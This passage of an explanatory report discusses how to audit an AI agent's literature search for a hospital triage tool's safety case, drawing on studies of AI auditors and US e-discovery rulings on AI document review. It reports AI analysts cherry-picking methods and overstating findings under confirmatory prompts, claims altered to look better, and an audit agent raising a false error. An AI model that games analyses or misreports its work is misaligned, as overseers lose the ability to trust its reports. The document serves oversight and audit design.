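*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) found that encouraging agents to search for supporting analyses changed their results far more than describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible, which had only a modest effect. It covers 4,946 analyses by four models on three questions, including whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the question, under the prompt that most strongly encouraged confirmation than under the most skeptical one.

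The two studies may disagree because Miao and colleagues had each agent try 100 analyses and choose one, which gave the agent's belief many chances to influence the result. The studies also used different models and questions. For a safety case, both the stated claim and any instruction to find support are worth examining.

In the study by Bertran and colleagues, the AI auditor read the full transcript of each analysis. It rejected 23% of the analyses run with a neutral prompt and 57% of those run with the strongest encouragement, often because the agent had searched through many methods or overstated its findings. Reading transcripts caught some of the selective work, but the prompts still affected the conclusions of the analyses that passed. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the exact prompts and showing the spread of results across many analyses.

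A reviewer needs to compare the choices made in each analysis to see where the analyses diverge. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a system that extracts these choices from code and groups the alternatives. The system found 317 points at which analyses could differ across 204 of the AI analyses of the referee question and 19 by human teams, but only 17 of these points were both common and seriously contested. Model use cost $804.

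From the AI agents' written reports alone, the system could recover only about 64% of the decisions it found in their code. Its map of those decisions is not fully dependable, since repeated runs on identical input found roughly 281 to 317 decision points, with rarely used choices accounting for most of the variation. Balaji and colleagues have not yet tested whether the map helps reviewers.

### Applying the m-value to a literature search

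These studies all concern the analysis of fixed datasets. Miao and colleagues suggest extending their method to choices of dataset, software and performance test. Judging a literature search would extend it further, and none of these studies has tried that.

For the triage search, the result T could be the share of relevant documents in the report that favour the claim. The hospital would run the agent 100 times on the saved collection, keep the runs that followed the protocol and compare their results with the reported 81%. If all 100 runs followed the protocol and two reached 81% or more, m would be 2 × 2/100 = 0.04, and the hospital would have reason to ask how the company came to submit such an unusual run.

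People would need to agree on the prompts for the comparison runs beforehand. If the protocol's question is neutral, neutral prompts make a better comparison, because 81% might look ordinary if half the runs used prompts that favoured the tool. People would also have to score each relevant document used in any run, but only once.

More seriously, the m-value compares a search only with other searches, not with the evidence itself. If the agent almost always misses hospital incident reports, most runs might favour the tool by four to one, and the company's report would look typical. The direction test could still expose the problem, because it includes documents the agent excluded or never opened.

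### Whether records help reviewers find problems

Checking a record is worthwhile only if reviewers find more problems with it than without it. Luo and colleagues tested this with an AI auditor that looked for four faults in automated machine-learning research: choosing easy test datasets, letting test data into training, misusing performance measures, and reporting only the best results. For each fault, the auditor judged 200 projects, half of which had that fault. It saw only the finished paper in one condition, and also saw the logs and code in the other.

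| | Paper only | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| **All four faults** | | |
| Accuracy | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Faults found | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| False alarms | 44.3% | 30.0% |
| **Reporting only the best results** | | |
| Accuracy | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Faults found | 32.0% | 67.0% |
| False alarms | 25.0% | 27.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did little better than chance. The records helped considerably, but the auditor's false alarms would still be a problem in practice. If ten of 100 reports had a fault, the auditor would, at its overall rates, catch about eight and wrongly flag 27 of the 90 sound reports, so fewer than one in four of its warnings would be right. For selective reporting, the fault closest to cherry-picking, the records more than doubled the share of cases found but did not reduce false alarms.

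The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the projects came from Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. All three are now old, and a current model might do better. The researchers planted some faults by hand and changed the logs to match, which may have made those faults easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

A more recent test produced a much larger difference. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves every step in an organised record, which separate audit agents can search. The researchers took 50 claims from one of the system's projects and altered 25 to make the results look better. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, the F1 score for identifying the altered claims was 0.965 with the record and 0.268 with the report alone. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

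The same auditor did less well on records from two other systems, and its mistakes show why it matters how a record is organised. In one record, a dataset's summary pointed to another file for the correct figure instead of stating it, and only three of six audits noticed that the report had inflated the figure from 44.3% to 58.7%. In the other case, the report left out a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. The evidence was scattered across several experiments, and all three audits missed the omission. This case is the closest to cherry-picking, because a reviewer has to notice something missing from the report.

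Most of the altered claims contradicted a figure in the record, so the auditor could catch them by comparing the two. Every statement in the triage report may match its source, even though 34 unfavourable studies are missing. High scores at finding false claims therefore don't show that an audit agent would notice the omission.

### What human reviewers can do in an hour

Queen and colleagues also gave eight human reviewers an hour to find planted errors in a paper the system had produced. Four had the paper and the code, while the other four also had the full record and an audit agent they could question.

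| Average per reviewer | Paper and code | With record and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The second group reported 33 problems, 14 of which matched a planted error. The first group reported 21, of which one matched. Some of the others may have been real errors that nobody had planted. In one session, the audit agent reported an error in the statistics but withdrew the claim when a reviewer challenged it, so people still have to check what these agents report.

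With only four people in each group, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The second group had both the record and an AI assistant, so the test can't separate their effects. A person with an hour and a thousand pages of raw logs might do no better than someone with only the paper. The test also came from the system's developers.

Everyone had the same hour, so the experiment measured how many errors people found, not how much time the record saved. For the triage checks, at ten minutes per document, one person would need 65 hours to read the 390 sampled documents and about seven more to score the direction of the 43 relevant ones. An audit agent could do the arithmetic, compare the log with the protocol and locate the passages behind each exclusion. If those quicker checks show the record is incomplete, the hospital can send it back before anyone starts reading the sample.

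## Deciding who may see the record

To check the triage search, the hospital has to look at material that the company left out of its safety case. The company may have good reasons to keep some of it private:

| Material in the record | Reason to restrict it | What the hospital still needs |
|---|---|---|
| A lawyer's advice about liability | Legal privilege | Assurance that it contains no test results missing from the rest of the record |
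| Hospital audits that identify patients | Privacy | Copies without the identifying details |
| Paywalled articles | Copyright and licence terms | Full citations, so that it can get its own copies |
| Unpublished evaluations and ranking settings | Trade secrets | The figures for missed cases and any cut-off in the search |
| A report on how patients could trick the tool into seeing them sooner | Security | Whether the flaw also causes missed cases |

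Each reason is legitimate, but the company could also use any of them to hide an unfavourable document. US courts have dealt with similar conflicts over e-discovery for years, and some rulings since 2024 have concerned generative AI.

### Schulte v. LinkedIn

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, subscribers to LinkedIn's paid service accuse the company of monopolising its market. LinkedIn planned to run 25 keyword searches on the files of 19 people, then use Relativity aiR, a generative AI tool, to decide which of the documents found were relevant. LinkedIn told the subscribers that the tool used no training set and made the final decisions, and that people checked samples from each category.

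The subscribers, who didn't object to the AI itself, asked the court to ban the keyword filter and have the tool read all 19 people's files, because the filter could remove relevant documents before they reached the AI. They also wanted LinkedIn's elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the AI's decisions.

Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests in an order signed on 30 June 2026. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes her reasons. On the filter, she found the subscribers had not shown that any of the 25 searches was too narrow. Two people's files alone came to about 800 gigabytes, so dropping the filter would have been a heavy burden. But she told the two sides to discuss the searches and let the subscribers return to court if they couldn't agree on changes.

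She gave two reasons for withholding the figures. First, the parties' existing agreement required LinkedIn only to disclose that it would use technology-assisted review (TAR), and she treated aiR as a form of TAR. Second, the subscribers were asking for "discovery on discovery", meaning evidence about how an opponent searched rather than about the facts of the case. Courts disfavour such requests unless the requesting side can point to a specific deficiency. The subscribers had pointed only to the size of the filtered collection, 204,444 documents, which she held was not enough on its own.

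The 12-page order sets no binding precedent, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*. One decision the order cites in favour of keyword filtering is the Biomet case, in which the search terms had an estimated recall of only about 60%.

### The argument for the rule

Lawyers who defend the rule start from the idea that the party with the files knows best how to search them. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, add that courts have long applied the same standards to keyword searches and older software. Arnold & Porter, in *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026), calls the result right because generative AI replaces only the predictive part of the process, while people still define the task and check the results.

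Cost is the other main argument. If every litigant could demand an audit of its opponent's search, a monopoly lawsuit could turn into a dispute over sampling methods. This argument applies more strongly to the filter than to the figures. Running the AI on several terabytes would be expensive, but LinkedIn was already checking samples, so it could have passed on the results cheaply. The main expense might have come later, from arguing over what those results meant.

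### When the evidence of a fault is in the withheld figures

Under *Schulte*, a party that didn't run the search must show a deficiency before it can see the elusion estimate, even though the estimate can itself reveal that the search missed many relevant documents. The triage hospital would have the same problem if it had only the company's report, with its 30 accurate citations.

A Delaware lawsuit shows how much an unmeasured search can miss. In *WorkCo v. LiquiFi*, a company called Toku accused a competitor, LiquiFi, of using its trade secrets. LiquiFi chose its own search terms, reviewed more than 12,000 documents and handed over 332. The court doubted that this was a reasonable effort and appointed a neutral expert, Tara Emory. LiquiFi hired new lawyers, who combined targeted searches with technology-assisted review (TAR) and produced 8,267 relevant documents. Sampling indicated that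 the new search found 88% to 98% of the relevant documents, while the first had found under 4%. Laster and Emory (2025) wrote in *Order Adopting Special Discovery Magistrate's Report* that the failure "would have remained unknown" without testing and sampling.

Both sides' search terms, including those Toku proposed, worked about as well as picking documents at random, so letting the opponent design the search would not have solved the problem. The case involved keywords rather than an AI agent, and most searches presumably work better. But the case still weakens the assumption that a company is good at searching its own files because it knows them.

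An outsider can sometimes find signs of a deficiency without the searcher's figures. Three documents on the hospital's private list never appeared in the triage results, which is more specific evidence than the size of the collection. The hospital could also compare the company's evidence with incident reports from other hospitals. These methods work only for evidence that someone else already has, so they would not reveal an unpublished company evaluation.

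### Orders and agreements that open the record

Two days after Beeler signed her order, Judge Thomas Hixson of the same district ordered Uber to reveal some of its rejected documents in *Federal Trade Commission v. Uber*, which is separate from the passenger assault cases. Uber's reviewers had marked about 10% of documents relevant. The FTC thought the reviewers were too strict, while Uber blamed broad search terms for the low rate. According to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026), Hixson saw "no real way to answer that question without data". He ordered a random sample of 300 documents that the reviewers had marked irrelevant when they first trained the software, excluding privileged ones.

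The FTC had a more specific complaint than the LinkedIn subscribers, but it didn't have to prove that Uber's decisions were wrong before seeing the sample. Hixson refused the FTC's other request, to raise the recall target from 75% to 85%, because Uber's main deadline was only 11 days away.

Older decisions about TAR are also divided. The *Insulin Pricing* court required sampling of all three groups. The Biomet judge declined to order the company to identify its training documents but urged it to reconsider. Quinn Emanuel's *The Evolving Landscape of AI in Defensive Document Discovery* (2026) lists several cases in which courts were satisfied once a party named its software and explained how it would check the results.

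Parties can agree to much more than a court would order. In *James v. Cerebras*, a protocol that the court entered on 7 July 2026 requires the parties to disclose every prompt that guides the AI, and any change to a prompt within three business days. They must also disclose how they filter documents before the AI processes them. *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (eDiscovery Today, 2026) reports that the parties expect elusion of no more than 3%.

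The hospital should not copy that last figure, because elusion, the share of set-aside documents that are relevant, can be low even when an agent misses most of the relevant documents. The triage agent found just 36% of them, yet elusion among its unread documents was an estimated 2%, which would pass. Even across all the documents it did not use, elusion would be only 3.2% (47/1,470).

Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) concludes from the *Schulte* and *Cerebras* cases that a party should negotiate access at the start. That advice suits the hospital, which has more power than a litigant. A litigant needs a judge to force its opponent to disclose anything, but the triage company needs the hospital's approval, and the hospital can refuse to consider a safety case without the record. The hospital should put the terms of access in the protocol before the first query.

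### Whether prompts are protected

US law generally protects "work product", the material that lawyers or their clients prepare for a lawsuit, because it can reveal their strategy. Whether this covers a prompt telling an AI which documents to select depends partly on what a court compares the prompt to. Quinn Emanuel offers three comparisons: search terms, which parties routinely share; the examples used to train older software, which courts have sometimes refused to make parties disclose; and written instructions to human reviewers, which are usually protected.

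Courts have not settled who may see the prompts lawyers use for AI document review. In *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026) advise lawyers to label these prompts as work product. They also point out that courts may yet order disclosure of the AI's written reasons for each decision, which would help a reviewer check why documents were excluded. The review tool aiR produces these reasons, along with an argument against its own conclusion.

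Court rulings on prompts depend less on the technology than on who wrote the prompt, why, and under what terms of service, according to Arnold & Porter's *The Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege, and Discovery* (2026). Minerva26 reports that courts protected prompts that litigants had written for their own cases in *Warner v. Gilbarco* and *Morgan v. V2X*. In *United States v. Heppner*, it reports, the user lost protection after using an AI tool outside the attorney-client relationship.

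Expert witnesses have less protection. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell*, the historian Naomi Oreskes wrote an expert report for an environmental group that is suing over the flood risk at an oil terminal. Her assistant used ChatGPT to find potentially relevant documents among those the defendants had handed over, and Oreskes read what it found. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that using ChatGPT to narrow down the documents was part of her method and ordered the group to answer questions about the prompts. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) describes the ruling as apparently the first of its kind in a federal court.

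A district judge has since upheld the ruling, according to Twigger's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026). Donovan's *Shell Wins AI Disclosure Ruling* (2026), a campaigner's article drafted with help from ChatGPT, reports that the group has until 18 December 2026 to comply. The group may not have much to disclose, since the assistant had not kept a complete log of prompts and outputs (The Initial Report, *When an Expert Team Used AI to Search Case Documents*, 2026). If nothing more exists, the group must sign a statement that it searched diligently.

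The triage agent's work is closer to that of Oreskes's assistant than to LinkedIn's document review, because the agent chose the evidence for a conclusion. The ruling doesn't apply to safety cases, and it left open whether lawyers' prompts are protected. But its reasoning supports giving the hospital's reviewer every prompt that shaped the search. If a lawyer helped write a prompt, the company can withhold separate legal advice and still share the prompt the agent received.

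### Expectations in research and regulation

Under PRISMA-S and PRISMA 2020, systematic reviewers, unlike litigants, should publish their full searches and list the studies that narrowly missed inclusion. They have less to keep confidential because most of their sources are published articles. For AI-run research, Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require authors to submit logs and code with their papers, because their AI auditor found far more faults when it had those records. A journal could let referees read a confidential log without publishing it.

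Regulators can often see more than the public. The EU's AI Act, for example, lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, authorities can get full access to a developer's documentation, training data and test data if they need it for their work. They can see source code only if they need it to judge compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. They must protect trade secrets.

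The Act gives these powers to authorities, not to hospitals, and it doesn't specifically require a record of how an agent searched for evidence. Its approach would still work for the triage record, because it allows routine checks without proof of a fault and keeps the most sensitive material closed until someone needs it.

### Three levels of access

The hospital and the company could divide the record like this:

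| Level | Who sees it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Anyone | The protocol and its amendments, the queries, the number of documents at each stage, a list of near misses, the number of runs, and the results of the sampling and direction tests |
| Full log | A reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement | Every prompt, ranked result, saved document, exclusion and run, apart from the contents of sealed documents |
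| Sealed copies | An independent person, if an agreed condition is met | Privileged advice, identifiable patient records and security-sensitive findings |

If a query would reveal a secret, such as the name of an unreleased product, the public summary can show the query with the secret blacked out and marked as redacted. The summary should also state how many documents are sealed and why. The full log should describe each sealed document separately, as a privilege log does, and include its hash.

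The reviewer should get the figures and samples automatically, without having to show that anything is wrong. Only the sealed copies need a specific reason to open them, and the protocol should list the reasons in advance:

- The document comes up in a random sample.
- Its description conflicts with something else in the record.
- The company's log doesn't match the hash that the hospital received.
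- A patient comes to serious harm in a way that the document might have predicted.

Random samples have to include sealed documents, or sealing would become an easy way to cherry-pick. The hospital estimated that 35 of the 74 relevant documents, or 47%, favoured the tool. If the company had sealed 12 unfavourable ones and the samples had skipped them, the estimate would have been 35 of 62, or 56%. When a sample includes a sealed document, an independent lawyer or doctor can read it and tell the reviewer only whether it is relevant and whether it favours the tool.

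Showing privileged advice to an outsider can also end the privilege. The *Cerebras* order states that handing over a privileged document doesn't waive privilege in that case or in other federal or state proceedings. A private agreement between the company and the hospital might not bind anyone else, so the company should take legal advice before it shares such a document.

The confidentiality agreement should also cover any AI the reviewer uses. In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, a defendant gave an AI agent access to a folder of confidential files without first certifying the safeguards required by the court's protective order. He argued that he had uploaded nothing, because the files stayed on his drive. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the judge ruled against him on 2 December 2026. The triage agreement should name the AI tools the reviewer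 may use and state where they will process the files, whether the provider can keep copies and when it must delete them.

### Choosing the reviewer and the samples

The company shouldn't choose its own reviewer. The hospital can propose someone with no financial ties to either side, and the company can object if it finds a conflict of interest. If they can't agree, the regulator or a professional body can choose. The company can pay if the fee is fixed beforehand and doesn't depend on the result. A neutral reviewer doesn't have to cause a long delay. In the Delaware case, Emory delivered her report about a month after the court appointed her.

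The reviewer should draw the samples, and only after the company has handed over the finished log and its final hash. If the company knew which 390 documents the reviewer would check, it could correct the agent's decisions on those and leave the rest alone.

The pool a sample is drawn from matters as much as drawing it at random. Uber wanted to sample the software's final output, while the FTC wanted to sample the human decisions that had first trained the software. Hixson chose the training decisions, partly because they would show whether the problem had existed from the start. For the triage search, the pool should be all 1,500 documents, because a sample from only the 500 that reached the model would miss anything the company's cut-off had removed.

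Reading the sample and scoring its relevant documents would take about 72 hours. At an assumed £100 an hour, this would cost £7,200, excluding any second opinions. The reviewer can publish the counts, the method and the conclusion without revealing any confidential text. The company should be able to correct factual errors before publication, but not block the findings.

### How long to keep the record

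The company should save prompts and results from the first trial query onward, since it can't reliably recreate them later. Quinn Emanuel advises lawyers to keep their complete prompt history and record the software version, settings, test results and any file types the AI couldn't read, even though they may never have to disclose this information.

For the triage tool, the company should keep the full log for as long as any hospital uses the tool, and then until the deadline for legal claims has passed. A patient may be harmed years after approval, and investigators would then want to know whether the agent had found a warning and excluded it. By comparison, the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to keep their technical documentation for at least ten years after the system goes on sale or into service.

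Patient details may need a shorter retention limit. The company can delete names once the reviewer no longer needs them, note the deletion in the log and keep the rest of the document. It should suspend all deletions if a lawsuit or investigation begins. The hospital should keep its own encrypted copy of the log, because the company might close or be sold.

### What a small search can leave out

Most searches don't need a neutral reviewer or sealed copies. Ahmadia and colleagues list the six factors US courts weigh to decide how much discovery is proportionate: the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's access to the information, each side's resources, how much the evidence would help, and whether its cost outweighs its benefit. The third factor, access to the information, favours disclosure in the triage case because the company has the whole record and the hospital has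 none of it.

If a hospital manager instead asks an agent for ideas about waiting-room signs and it runs five queries, the manager can skip the formal protocol, second screener, outside hash and recall estimate. The software should still save the prompt, queries, results, list of opened pages and reason for stopping, because this takes almost no effort. If the answer looks odd, someone can spend ten minutes reading the titles the agent skipped.

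How much to record and check should depend on the stakes, not the length of the search. Five queries about whether a drug is safe for newborn babies deserve more scrutiny than 500 about signs. A low-stakes search can become important later. If the triage company wants to reuse an informal summary in its safety case, it should treat that summary as a source of leads and run a new search under the full protocol.
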